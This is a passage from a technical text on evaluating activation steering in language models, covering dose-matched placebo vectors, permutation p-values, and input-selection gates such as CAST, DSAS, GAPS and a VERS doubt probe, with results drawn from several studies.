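α_r = α · ‖uᵀW‖ / ‖rᵀW‖,

calculated separately for each matrix. Ruscio and Thompson first used the same α for both and later repeated the test with matched sizes on four versions of Pythia-410M, a small language model. At α = 0.5, the real edit lowered the log-probability of the target words by 3.8 to 4.1 nats, which divides their probability by roughly 45 to 60. Matched random edits lowered it by an average of only 0.02 to 0.03 nats.

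This control replaces u with r throughout the edit, which changes both the read direction and the write direction. On an activation h, the real edit adds −α(uᵀWh)·u, so its read direction is Wᵀu and its write direction is u. To keep the selection rule, an experimenter should replace only the u outside the parentheses, which gives the weight change −α·r(uᵀW). Because r has length one, this change is already the same size as the real edit.

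Length also says little about how strongly a push affects the output. The usual measure for that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the intervention:

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p(x) is the original probability of token x, q(x) is its probability under the intervention, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if nothing changes, and it grows as the intervention takes probability away from tokens that were originally likely. If a model divides its probability 90/10 between two tokens, a shift to 80/20 gives a divergence of 0.04 nats, and a shift to 72/28 gives 0.10 nats. Off-target KL is the average divergence on prompts unrelated to the behaviour under test.

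*SteerCheck* explains why this can be a better dose than length. For a small push of length c along a unit vector v,

D ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv. If the placebo's value is a quarter of the real vector's, it disturbs the output a quarter as much at equal length and has to be twice as long to match. After matching, the vectors can still differ in how much of the disturbance moves the model towards the intended behaviour, which is what the test should measure.

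The match in divergence holds only for the prompts and the number of tokens used to calculate it. This matters for selectivity because two vectors that disturb recipe questions equally may disturb medical questions by very different amounts. The developer should therefore measure the divergence on both groups of questions, even if she matches it on only one.

### Three placebos at 109 settings

*How Far Can You Steer?* tested difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user), in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each vector, the study first chose the layer with the largest effect on validation questions, then chose strengths that kept losses on three general benchmarks within fixed limits. This produced 109 distinct combinations of vector, layer and strength. The study froze these combinations before comparing the vectors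 with placebos, using 20 draws of each kind of placebo.

The score is the change in the probability of the intended answer on new questions with two possible answers. The real vectors raised this probability by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). The placebo figures below are pooled across the four models.

| Placebo | Mean gain | Settings where the real vector beat the placebos' 97.5th percentile |
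|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled-label vector | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random vector matched on off-target KL | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The near-zero means are only weak evidence that the placebos had little effect. A random vector r is as likely as −r, and small pushes along the two have opposite effects, so the average would be close to zero even if every placebo had a large effect. The same is true of shuffled labels, because reversing every coin flip gives the opposite vector. The last column is more informative because it depends on how widely the placebos' effects vary, and by that measure the shuffled-label vectors were the strictest control.

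Twenty draws also limit what the study can show about any single setting. Suppose the real vector is nothing special. Then it and its 20 placebos are 21 draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to have the largest effect. The real vector will come first by chance 1 time in 21. If k of B placebos do at least as well as the real vector, the one-sided p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

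With B = 20 placebo directions, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the real vector's effect. If the experimenter tests three kinds of placebo and multiplies the p-value by three to correct for this, the lowest possible value is about 0.14.

The 97.5th percentile has the same problem. With 20 values, the usual calculation puts it between the largest and the second largest, so an ordinary vector would exceed it between 4.8% and 9.5% of the time, not 2.5%. The study calls the comparison descriptive. Still, chance would produce about 10 such settings out of 109 at most, far fewer than the 79 for the hardest placebo. The settings aren't independent, since they come from only 28 vectors, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

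### Placebos that contain the real vector

*SteerCheck* used many more draws to test a single vector, which was meant to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model less sycophantic. The researchers started with 100 placebos of each kind, but the lowest corrected p-value this allows is 3/101, or about 0.03, and they needed one below 0.01. They therefore used 320, which lowers the minimum to 3/321, or 0.0093. They scaled every vector to an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11 and measured how far it shifted the log-odds between two answers on 128 questions.

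The real vector shifted them by 4.23. None of the random vectors or combinations of main directions matched this, so both comparisons gave a p-value of 0.0093. Four of the 320 sign-randomised vectors matched it, giving a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, so the real vector failed that comparison.

The researchers later rebuilt all 960 placebos from the stored random seed and compared them with the real vector.

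| Placebo | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 |
| Combination of main directions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 |
| Sign-randomised vector | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 |

The four sign-randomised vectors that matched the real one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close copies of the vector they were supposed to control for.

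It may seem odd that random signs leave so much of the original direction. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference dᵢ has length 1 and a component of 0.6 along the real direction. Random signs cancel most of that component, leaving about 0.06 in the average. But they also cancel most of everything else, so the average has a length of only about 0.1. When the experimenter rescales it to full length, the component returns to about 0.6. In general, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

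A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where u is the unit vector along the real direction and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples doesn't help. For this vector A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of layer and dataset, all from two related Qwen series, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

About half of these placebos point away from the real vector, so their effects average out. The other half can work very well. This probably explains why the vectors in *How Far Can You Steer?* beat the shuffled-label threshold least often, although that study doesn't report the cosines.

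A test against sign-randomised placebos has little power to separate the real vector from near copies of it, so failing to beat the placebos is poor evidence that the content doesn't matter. The p-value is still valid as long as the labels within each pair would be interchangeable if the concept made no difference. An experimenter could subtract each placebo's overlap with the real vector and rescale, but the real vector would then no longer be interchangeable with the placebos, and the argument behind the formula for p would fail. *SteerCheck* recommends reporting the cosines between the real vector and the placebos alongside the p-value, which requires only the stored activations.

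Rebuilt placebos that only partly overlapped with the real vector still had most of its effect. Those with a cosine near 0.3 had 73% of it, and those near 0.5 had 85%. Matching on KL may contribute to this, because if the rest of a placebo barely affects the output, the matching procedure lengthens the placebo until the shared part is almost as long as in the real vector. Either way, beating random vectors doesn't show that the tested vector is the only one that works, or even that it is much better than many others.

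The random placebos in this experiment had an average effect of 1.12, which is 26% of the real vector's. The effects of opposite vectors evidently didn't cancel, so part of the shift was a response to any added vector, whatever its direction. Subtracting 1.12 from the real vector's effect would leave 3.11 for its content. If the two parts simply added up, reversing the real vector should have produced −3.11 + 1.12, or about −2.0, but the measured effect was −3.9. A placebo's average effect is therefore only a rough estimate of how much of the real vector's effect is unrelated to its content.

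### Vectors from the same task and from others

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve used comparison directions with much more structure. They tested function vectors, which average the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to a task. The tasks were translating English to Spanish in a Llama model and changing present tense to past tense in a Qwen model. Each test prompt contained worked examples with scrambled answers, and the vector had to restore the correct behaviour. An effect of 1 equals the gain from copying in a correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

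| Direction, all of equal length | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's function vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Structured comparison directions | at most 0.085 | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random vector | at most 0.085 | 0.175 |

The effect was specific to the function vector in Llama, but in Qwen all three structured directions did better than the vector under test.

Two of those three directions in Qwen contain the right task, so their success doesn't show that content is irrelevant. One is the difference between the activations for the correct and scrambled versions of the same prompt, and the other is the average of that difference over other prompts. The third direction is the function vector for a different task. It reached at least 0.612, which suggests that much of the effect in Qwen came from something that function vectors share. A random vector also had about a third of the real vector's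 effect.

The same two directions make the Llama result harder to interpret. They also contain the right task in Llama, but they had little or no effect there at the same length. The function vector must contain something that the natural difference between the prompts lacks, and that something may not be knowledge of how to translate.

Both comparisons used very large doses. The function vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between correct and scrambled prompts in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. At that typical length, its effects fell to 0.017 and 0.007 respectively. Steering was also less specific in Qwen, which received the more extreme push. This would make sense if very large pushes overwhelm later layers regardless of their direction. Two models are too few to establish that pattern, especially since each was tested on a different task and layer, chosen because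 steering worked well there.

### When the placebo has a large effect

Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, tried to improve three models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They built one vector from written statements about pneumonia and another from X-rays with and without it. A third came from affirmative and negative answers and contained no information about disease. For each combination of model and vector, they also wrote 20 random vectors of the same length at the same layer.

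The score was F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases that a model finds with the share of its pneumonia diagnoses that are correct. In a model called CheXOne, all three vectors scored within or near the range of the random vectors. In MedGemma, the vector from the statements about pneumonia raised F1 from 0.576 to 0.868, but the vector for saying yes raised it to 0.873.

Vectors without medical content can do so well because most of the X-rays in the dataset show pneumonia. There are 390 with pneumonia and 234 without, so a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.769. Any push towards yes can therefore improve a model that answers no too often, and about half of all random vectors should push that way. To remove this advantage, Farina and colleagues gave each version of the model its own threshold for answering yes, chosen on separate images. Unsteered MedGemma then scored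 0.891, and the steered versions scored between 0.885 and 0.899. Steering had mostly changed how readily the model answered yes and had little effect on how well it distinguished sick patients from healthy ones.

Only the third model, NV-Reason, clearly improved after this correction. Its F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the statements and to 0.873 with the X-rays. The starting score is exactly what it would get by answering yes to everything. Before steering, the model gave very little probability to either "Yes" or "No", so some of the gain may come from making it answer in the expected format. The vector for saying yes raised its F1 only to 0.798.

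In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the vector was meant to change the share of story events that affect the relationships between characters. The study's random vector lowered that share by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and by 7.8 at strength 32. At strength 16, this placebo effect changes which direction of steering seems stronger. The real vector raised the share by 17.1 points and its reverse lowered it by 24.4, but measured against the random vector, the changes are 23.7 points upwards and 17.8 downwards.

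It isn't clear which baseline is right. The random vector is better if any push of that size makes stories less social, but the unsteered model is better if this particular vector happened to discourage social events. The researchers could have distinguished these cases by also writing the random vector in reverse, because a general disruption would lower the share in both directions. More random vectors would also help, because with a single placebo the p-value from the formula above can't be lower than 1/2.

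Steering in both directions along a real vector can also reveal a general response to being steered. In a pilot with a Gemma model, the same study found that steering in either direction lowered the share of social events at high strengths, and that many of the stories broke down. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports something similar for hallucination. When the models answered freely, steering towards hallucination and away from it both raised the average score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Its placebos covered only questions with two answer options, so they couldn't have detected this.

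### What beating a placebo leaves open

If a real vector clearly beats a well-matched placebo, its content matters. At that dose, it contains something that the placebo lacks and that promotes the behaviour. This doesn't show that the content explains the selectivity. For that, the developer needs to compare two differences:

(real − placebo, in scope) − (real − placebo, out of scope)

Most placebo tests measure a direction's effect but not its selectivity. The average gain of 0.124 in *How Far Can You Steer?* comes from questions about the steered behaviour, so it is not evidence of selectivity. In the invented example from the section on credit, the real direction beat the placebo in both groups, but without a gate its content contributed only 0.02 to the gap between the groups.

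This happened with MedGemma. The pneumonia-statement vector beat the random vectors at the original threshold, so its content did affect the answers. But with suitable thresholds, the steered model was no better than the unsteered one (0.885 against 0.891). The content seems to have shifted the scores for sick and healthy patients alike.

Content can also cause the unwanted effects. The weight edit by Ruscio and Thompson suppressed its target words far more than random edits did, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 31% to 65%. Matched random edits raised it by at most 2%. The researchers then split the vector u into two parts. The part in the 50 directions that the output layer responds to most strongly lowered the targets by 3.0 to 3.6 nats but doubled or tripled perplexity. The other part lowered them by 1.3 to 1.5 nats without measurably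 raising perplexity. The whole vector at half strength had a similar effect on the targets, lowering them by 1.6 to 1.7 nats, but raised perplexity by 7% to 17%. The second part was therefore more selective than the whole vector, which the comparison with random edits couldn't have shown.

A vector can beat a placebo without representing the concept it's named after. *SteerCheck* tested its anti-sycophancy vector for Qwen, and another for a DeepSeek model, on 64 facts, each with one prompt where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. A vector that corrects errors should help with the first prompt and not affect the second. Scoring each model in two ways gave four tests. In all four, the vectors raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three they also lowered it when the user was right. This looks more like a tendency to contradict the user than a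 preference for the truth, and a test with only mistaken users would have missed it. The result also depended on the format. In freely written answers, DeepSeek gave mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were right, while Qwen barely changed.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve found a different mismatch when they kept the task the same but changed the labels for its answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the function vector's effect did not reverse with them, so part of that effect was tied to particular words. A random vector isn't tied to particular words in this way, so outperforming one doesn't show whether a vector is for "the right answer" or for the word that happened to be right.

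### Selective damage from a placebo

A placebo can also produce a selectivity gap if a real gate controls where it is written. Suppose a random vector is long enough to derail 60% of the answers it is added to, regardless of topic, and a gate fires on 90% of medical questions and 10% of others. The placebo then derails 54% of medical answers and 6% of the rest, a gap of 48 percentage points, even though the vector has no content. The split from the section on credit attributes this whole gap to the rule, and the gap would disappear if the gate were always on.

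If the developer counts every response without medical advice as a refusal, this damage will look like success. General benchmarks won't expose it, because the gate rarely fires on them. Good scores under a gate show that ordinary questions are mostly unaffected, but they are very little evidence of how destructive the vector is where it's written. Ungated tests suggest that the damage can be considerable. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, steering at strengths that satisfied a 3-point limit on three benchmarks still raised perplexity on ordinary text by an average of 6.6%. The damage tended to be greater when the push was longer relative to the activation, with a rank correlation of 0.82. A gate would confine most of the damage from such a vector to people asking medical questions, but wouldn't reduce it for them.

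The developer should therefore count clear refusals and broken answers separately, for both the refusal vector and the placebo. Suppose that with her gate, the refusal vector produces 72 refusals and 8 broken answers per 100 medical questions, while a placebo at the same dose produces no refusals and 54 broken answers. The gate then explains why both vectors affect mainly medical questions, and the content of her vector explains why the assistant refuses them instead of giving broken answers. If the refusal vector also produced mostly broken answers, she would have a good detector of medical questions but no evidence that her vector makes the assistant refuse.

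## Dose-matched gates: testing which inputs are chosen

To test a gate, an experimenter keeps the write direction, layer and strength fixed, and replaces the rule that decides where to write with one that delivers the same dose. For the medical assistant, the experimenter would replace the probe's decisions with random ones made at the same rate.

### How CAST, DSAS and GAPS decide when to act

CAST (Conditional Activation Steering), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a gate to decide once per input whether to steer the model. They collect activations for prompts that meet a condition and prompts that don't, and use the main direction of variation between them as a condition vector. As the model reads a new prompt, the gate computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection onto this vector, and fires if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold.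 A search picks the layer, threshold and side that best separate the training prompts. Once the gate fires, CAST adds the refusal vector at every later step.

The table shows refusal rates before and after conditional steering, on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% | 42.7 points |
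| OLMo | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% | 32.3 points |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% | 62.6 points |

Lee and colleagues compare the gate with constant steering, which raised refusals on all prompts. For a gate that acts on whole inputs, this comparison is nearly enough to rule out a random gate. A random gate that fires on a share p of inputs has p times the gap of constant steering, so it could reach 62.6 points in Hermes only if constant steering had at least that gap. That would require the constantly steered model to refuse harmful prompts at least 81 percentage points more often than harmless ones. If it refused everything, the gap would be −18.3 points, because the unsteered model already refuses harmful prompts more often. Reversing the comparison with the threshold also made the gate fire on exactly the inputs it had previously skipped, and the model then refused harmless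 prompts. Since the vector was the same, the change in which prompts were refused came from the gate.

It is less clear what the gate detects, because the harmful and harmless test prompts came from different datasets and a difference in style could have helped the gate tell them apart. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues removed much of that difference by paraphrasing the same 1,300 everyday prompts to involve hate speech, legal opinions and three other topics. They then made the model refuse everything except one topic. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and generally better for topics whose meaning was far from the others. The rules shared one refusal vector, so the variation probably reflects how well the gate separates each topic, though the topics may also differ in how easily the vector causes refusals.

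Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a number between 0 and 1 for every token and layer. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic classifier at each layer to distinguish inputs with the unwanted behaviour from a control set that steering should leave alone. The classifier's output s then mixes the original activation t with its steered version T(t):

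t′ = (1 − s)·t + s·T(t)

If T adds a fixed vector αv, this simplifies to t + s·α·v, where s is the selection rule. The classifier is trained on activations averaged over whole inputs because individual tokens have no labels, so it may classify inputs accurately but still select tokens poorly.

Running the same T with and without DSAS's gate isolates the gate's effect. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general ability with the gate than without it. The trade-off curve covers many steering strengths, so weaker constant steering can't explain the improvement. But the curve doesn't test whether steering fewer tokens, chosen at random, would have done as well. DSAS also outperformed CAST and two other conditional methods, but comparing complete methods tests the gate only if they all make the same change to the activations.

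Another version trains the gate and the steering map together. When the training objective only rewarded making unwanted inputs resemble desired ones, the gate rose to nearly 1 for every token and the method became plain steering. That objective didn't discourage changes to other inputs, so a penalty for changing the control set was added. A random gate is harder to interpret as a control for this version, because the map has adapted to the gate it was trained with.

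GAPS, by Fereidouni and colleagues, is a harder case because, besides its gate, it has a mask m(h) that switches single coordinates of the vector on and off. In simplified form, the model receives

h′ = h + g(x) · α · (m(h) ⊙ v),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Because v has length one, the length of the masked vector equals its cosine with v. A mask that keeps half of v's squared length therefore shortens the push to 71% and turns it by 45 degrees. Two inputs with different masks receive different directions, so the mask belongs to both the selection rule and the write direction.

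Setting g to 1 and leaving the mask in place compares the scalar gate with constant steering. Removing the mask changes the dose, the direction and the dependence on the input all at once. The random choice of units in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* has a similar ambiguity, since writing to different units also changes the direction. A cleaner control gives each input the mask computed for another input and rescales the push to its original length. This keeps the set of written directions roughly the same and changes only which input receives which direction. If the selectivity gap survives swapping masks among medical questions but shrinks after swapping them between medical and other questions, the masks help to distinguish the two groups.

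### Control gates

A control gate can match the real one in several respects, and each match rules out a different explanation.

| Control gate | What it shares with the real gate | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random at the same rate | Number of inputs or tokens steered | Whether the gate's choices matter |
| Fixed schedule | Number and typical positions of steered tokens | Whether the gate uses more than position |
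| Always on at reduced strength | Total length of the pushes | Whether concentrating the push matters |
| Oracle, with labels known in advance | Direction and strength only | Whether better detection would help |
| Replay of recorded decisions | Every decision, while the direction changes | Whether the direction matters at an equal dose |

The random gate is the basic control. For gates that act on tokens, the experimenter should run it several times. If the real gate fires in bursts, a random gate that switches on for several tokens at a time is a better match than independent coin flips, which scatter the steered tokens. For a soft gate like the one in DSAS, the equivalent control shuffles the recorded gate values among tokens, which preserves their average and spread.

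A gate that usually fires early might beat random firing simply because early tokens shape the rest of the answer. A fixed schedule controls for this by steering at preset positions, each chosen as often as the real gate chooses it. In *VERS*, which shortens a reasoning model's working, the starting point mattered little. Steering that began after 0, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens saved between 44% and 52% of tokens, and no change in accuracy was distinguishable from zero on 200 questions.

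Constant steering at reduced strength is the easiest alternative to a gate. If the gate fires on half of the tokens, steering every token at half strength adds the same total length, although the effect can be very different. On 400 maths questions in *VERS*, halving the strength cut the accuracy loss from 3.1 to 1.6 points but reduced the token saving only from 32.2% to 29.8%. A developer who wants fewer side effects should try this before training a probe.

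An oracle gate uses the correct labels, so its result shows how much a perfect probe could add. In the invented example from the section on credit, an oracle would raise the selectivity gap from 0.41 to 0.50. If the difference were much smaller, the developer would gain little from retraining her probe. Oracles are harder to build for tokens, because the right decision can depend on text that doesn't exist yet. For example, a moment of doubt is useful if it leads the model to correct its answer, but steering changes what follows. The experimenter would need to generate text from each candidate token with and without steering, and compare the outcomes.

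### When steering changes the gate's readings

Swapping the write direction can change which tokens the gate selects, even if the experimenter doesn't change the gate. Suppose a gate steers tokens whose alignment with the target is low. The real vector raises the alignment of later tokens, so the gate soon fires less often. A placebo doesn't raise it, so the gate keeps firing and the model receives a larger dose.

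A linear model from *Right Token, Right Time* shows how large the difference can be. In that model, each token's alignment s depends partly on the previous token's, and steering the previous token adds a constant. If the gate steers a share p of tokens, the average alignment settles at

s = b + K·p,

where b is the unsteered level and K is the long-run gain from steering every token. Let the gate fire with probability p = a − c·s. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

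p = (a − c·b) / (1 + c·K).

With the invented values a − c·b = 0.6 and c = 0.25, a real vector with K = 2 receives a share of 0.4 and a placebo with K = 0 a share of 0.6. The placebo would be written on 50% more tokens, so it would look more disruptive than it would at an equal dose.

Replay solves this by recording which tokens the gate chose under the real direction and applying the placebo to those same tokens. An experimenter could instead recalibrate the gate for each direction, but that matches only the rate at which it chooses tokens, and the tokens themselves might still be very different.

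The need for replay depends on the method. CAST doesn't need it when it has a single rule, because steering can't affect the gate before it fires, and once it fires, steering stays on regardless of later activations. With several rules, one rule's vector can change the activation that another rule's gate depends on. In DSAS, steering at early layers moves activations away from the unwanted region, so the gates at later layers apply less steering. A placebo that left the activations where they were would therefore receive stronger steering at those later layers.

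Replay becomes less exact when the model generates its own text, because once the two runs differ by a word, token 57 in one no longer corresponds to token 57 in the other. The experimenter can avoid this by feeding both runs the same text and comparing the probabilities of its tokens, but this doesn't show what the model would have written.

In a related test, *VERS* ran 789 steered answers through the model twice, with and without steering, keeping the text fixed. The probability of the token just after a steered point changed by a median factor of 793, but 99.1% of the other probabilities changed by less than 20%. Steering thus affected later tokens mainly through the words it had already produced. If the same holds for a gate's readings, which the test didn't measure, a gate that reads an unsteered pass over the current text would still make different decisions under another direction,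 because the text itself would differ.

### Choosing tokens on a fixed budget

*Right Token, Right Time* gives the most direct evidence that which inputs a gate selects can matter. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were steered to continue toxic prompts without the toxicity, or neutral prompts with fear or sadness. For each model and target, all gates used the same vector, layer and strength. Each vector was the sum of the decoder directions of the ten sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most between target and neutral texts. Separate classifiers scored the continuations, and the results are averages over three runs.

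The simplest of the new gates takes the inner product of the activation and the steering vector, and steers the tokens that are least aligned with the target. Another adds a memory. It measures how far the current token falls short of a desired alignment, e, and keeps a running average of this shortfall, ē, over roughly the last five tokens. It then steers with probability

p = p₀ + 1.0·e + 0.2·ē,

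limited to the range from 0 to 1. The other gates fire when the next token is uncertain, when uncertainty has just risen, or when the autoencoder reconstructs the activation well. The control is a biased coin, flipped separately for each token.

Each gate had to steer the same share of tokens. The researchers set each gate's threshold (or p₀) on 100 held-out examples with steering switched on, because a setting chosen on unsteered text would have made the gate fire too rarely. The gates fired at close to their target rates on new prompts, and the two alignment gates fired no more often than the random one.

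At the smallest budgets, the alignment gates moved behaviour two to three times as far as random steering, and they led in all six combinations of model and target. The uncertainty gates trailed by a similar factor. Like the alignment gates, they respond to a property of the text, but apparently not one that shows where the vector will help. The differences necessarily shrank as the budget grew, because all gates are identical once they steer every token. For the two emotions, steering about half of the tokens with the memory gate achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

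Another test separated the memory from the current reading. The researchers steered Gemma away from toxicity at half the tokens in every case.

| What sets the probability of steering | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it is constant | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| The running average | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| The current token | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

The full gate doubled the effect of random steering and kept perplexity close to the unsteered value of 8.4. Reading the current token accounted for three quarters of the improvement in toxicity. The memory added another 0.03, not much more than the standard deviation between runs (0.02). The formula makes a small contribution plausible, because a lasting shortfall raises the probability of steering by 1.2 times its size, and a shortfall that changes sign with every token still changes the probability by 1.02 times its size.

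Gates that steer the same number of tokens may still give different doses, however. After each push, the program restores the activation's original length and limits its component along the steering vector to between 0 and 40. For fear in Gemma, the push has length 30. Ignoring the length adjustment, a token with a component of 35 can gain only 5, while a token with a component of 5 gains the full 30. The alignment gates tend to select tokens with smaller components, so they may deliver more steering per token than the random gate. Reporting how far each gate moved the activations would show whether this explains part of the alignment gates' advantage.

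The alignment gates also read the same vector they write, apart from the sign. A low reading marks a token that can still move further along the vector, so firing and effect should be correlated almost by construction. That correlation gives a gate its value under the covariance formula, but it doesn't show that the gate detects fear or toxicity. An experimenter could test this by reading with a separately trained probe while still writing the original vector. Changing the written vector instead would require replay, because the new vector would no longer raise the quantity the gate reads.

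All of these prompts were in scope, so the results show a larger effect rather than a larger selectivity gap. The closest thing to an out-of-scope test steered Gemma away from toxicity on 200 ordinary instructions. At the 50% setting, perplexity rose from 23.0 to 30.2 with the random gate, but only to 24.5 and 23.9 with the alignment gates. The published firing rates cover only the toxicity and emotion tests. The alignment gates may have fired less often on the ordinary instructions because these contain little toxicity. That would be useful selectivity between inputs, but the doses would no longer be equal.

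### Sparing useful doubt

*VERS* reports a less successful gate. Its vector, N, was made using a pair of models that translate activations into words and back. The researcher chose 35 points in one solution where a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters was about to generate text expressing self-doubt, and edited the description of the activation at each point so that it predicted an ordinary next step instead. N is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and the original descriptions. The program adds N at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, scaled to match the length of the current activation.

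On MATH-500, a set of maths problems in five levels of difficulty, this saved 31.3% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. Three random vectors of the same length, written at the same places, made the answers 5% to 8% longer and changed accuracy by between 0 and 0.35 points. Both the saving and the loss of accuracy therefore depended on N's direction. A stricter comparison used a vector from another method, built from ordinary and reflective paragraphs. At half strength and on the same schedule, it saved 19.5% of tokens on a different set of 400 problems, while N saved 29.8%.

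On the same 400 problems, the researcher also varied only the rule, banning the words that typically open a paragraph of doubt instead of steering. Banning them at the paragraph breaks where N would have been written cut token use by 24.8% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Banning them everywhere cut token use by 30.5% and lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. As in other comparisons with an always-on rule, the narrower rule also intervened less.

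N had no effect on accuracy at the easiest level of MATH-500 but lowered it by 8.2 points at the hardest, possibly because hard problems need more of the checks that N suppresses. To find those checks, the researcher stopped the model before and after each episode of doubt and made it give an answer. Of 43,539 episodes, 1.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the researcher called these productive. Another 41.4% left a right answer unchanged. The researcher called these redundant, though they may still prevent later mistakes. Most of the remaining episodes began and ended with a wrong answer.

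The researcher first tried to spare productive doubt by rebuilding the direction from redundant episodes only, from productive episodes only, and from all episodes. The three directions had cosines of 0.98 to 0.99 with one another, so at most about 4% of the squared length of any one was orthogonal to another. On hard problems, the redundant-only direction cut token use by 30.2% and accuracy by 3.7 points, much like N (29.5% and 3.3 points). The directions may be similar because of how they were built. If the edit replaces a prediction of doubt with the same ordinary step each time, it will mostly capture what all doubt has in common. The activations differed more, since a probe could distinguish productive from redundant episodes with an AUC of 0.75.

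The second attempt kept N and changed the rule. A probe used the activation at every paragraph break to predict whether productive doubt would come next, with an AUC of 0.84 on held-out questions. When the probe's score was high, the program stopped steering for that break and the next three. The control also paused steering for four breaks at a time, but started the pauses at random.

The probe's pauses left about as many breaks unsteered as the random ones, but clearly saved fewer tokens (20.1% against 29.5%). Accuracy was also one percentage point lower with the probe. That difference could be chance (95% interval −2.7 to +0.6 points), but the interval includes at most a small benefit from the probe. Matching the two arms on tokens saved would probably not help the probe, because random pauses would have to become more frequent, and less steering should reduce accuracy less.

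The probe's pauses preserved more productive doubt than random pauses did, but released even more redundant doubt. The probe may have learned mainly to predict doubt of any kind, since a detector that did only that would score about as well. Of the 150,501 paragraph breaks in the data, 43,539 came before some kind of doubt and 769 before productive doubt. A detector that identified all upcoming doubt but did not distinguish between kinds would rank every productive case above the 71% of other breaks that precede no doubt, and tie it with the remaining 29%. Counting ties as half, its AUC would be 0.86, compared with the probe's 0.84. If it fired at 10% of breaks, it would catch about 35% of the productive cases. The probe, set to fire at 10% of breaks in unsteered text, caught 36.6%.

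Productive doubt is also rare, which makes this worse. It follows only 0.5% of breaks, so these figures imply that roughly 1 firing in 50 was correct. For a pause, near misses do much more harm than random errors, because a pause before redundant doubt lets a whole run of it continue, while a pause before an ordinary step does almost no harm.

The control also differed from the probe in timing. While steering was on, the probe fired at 12.1% of breaks, up from 10% in unsteered text, though the problems were also harder. If those firings had been independent, the four-break pauses would have left about 40% of breaks unsteered. Only 27.8% were unsteered, which suggests that the firings came in bursts. Random pauses matched the share of unsteered breaks but probably not their clustering. Applying the probe's recorded pattern from one problem to another would have matched both.

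Another test in the study started steering only after the model had given the same answer at four breaks in a row. This cut the remaining reasoning by 75% with little measured change in accuracy (−0.3 points, interval −3.2 to +2.7). A rule based on the model's answers might work better than a probe, but the test had no control that steered equally often at other times, so we can't yet attribute the result to the rule.

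### Why one gate beat random choice and the other did not

The gates have different tasks in the two studies. In *Right Token, Right Time*, every prompt calls for the same change, and a badly chosen token mostly wastes part of the steering budget. In *VERS*, the gate must find the rare cases where a usually desirable change is unwanted. The *VERS* gate also steers at 72% of paragraph breaks. In *Right Token, Right Time*, gates had the largest advantage over random choice when they steered about a tenth of all tokens, and they had begun to converge at budgets near 70%.

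The gates also predict different things. Alignment with the steering vector is closely related to the effect of steering at the current token. The VERS probe predicts whether an episode of doubt would correct the answer. That is only indirectly related to the effect of steering, because the model might have corrected the answer later anyway, or the steered model might have avoided the mistake. A better training target would be the difference in final accuracy between steering and not steering at that point. Measuring this takes a lot of compute, since the model has to finish its answer both ways.

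In both results, the informed gates selected tokens where the decision whether to steer had more effect than it did at random tokens, even at an equal firing rate. The alignment gates added a push when they fired, so the extra effect moved the behaviour further towards the target, but the probe withheld a push when it fired, so the extra effect was a larger loss of the intended shortening.

Accurate detection alone therefore doesn't make a gate useful. Suppose the medical assistant already refuses 60 of 100 medical questions before steering, and the developer's probe recognises exactly those 60, perhaps because they mention drugs by name. If the probe never fires on other topics and ranks the remaining medical questions no higher than questions about cooking, its AUC is 0.8. This gate would add no refusals, while a gate that fired on a random 60% of medical questions would reach about 24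 of the 40 that the assistant still answers.

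## Knowledge edits and unlearning: trigger and content in changed weights

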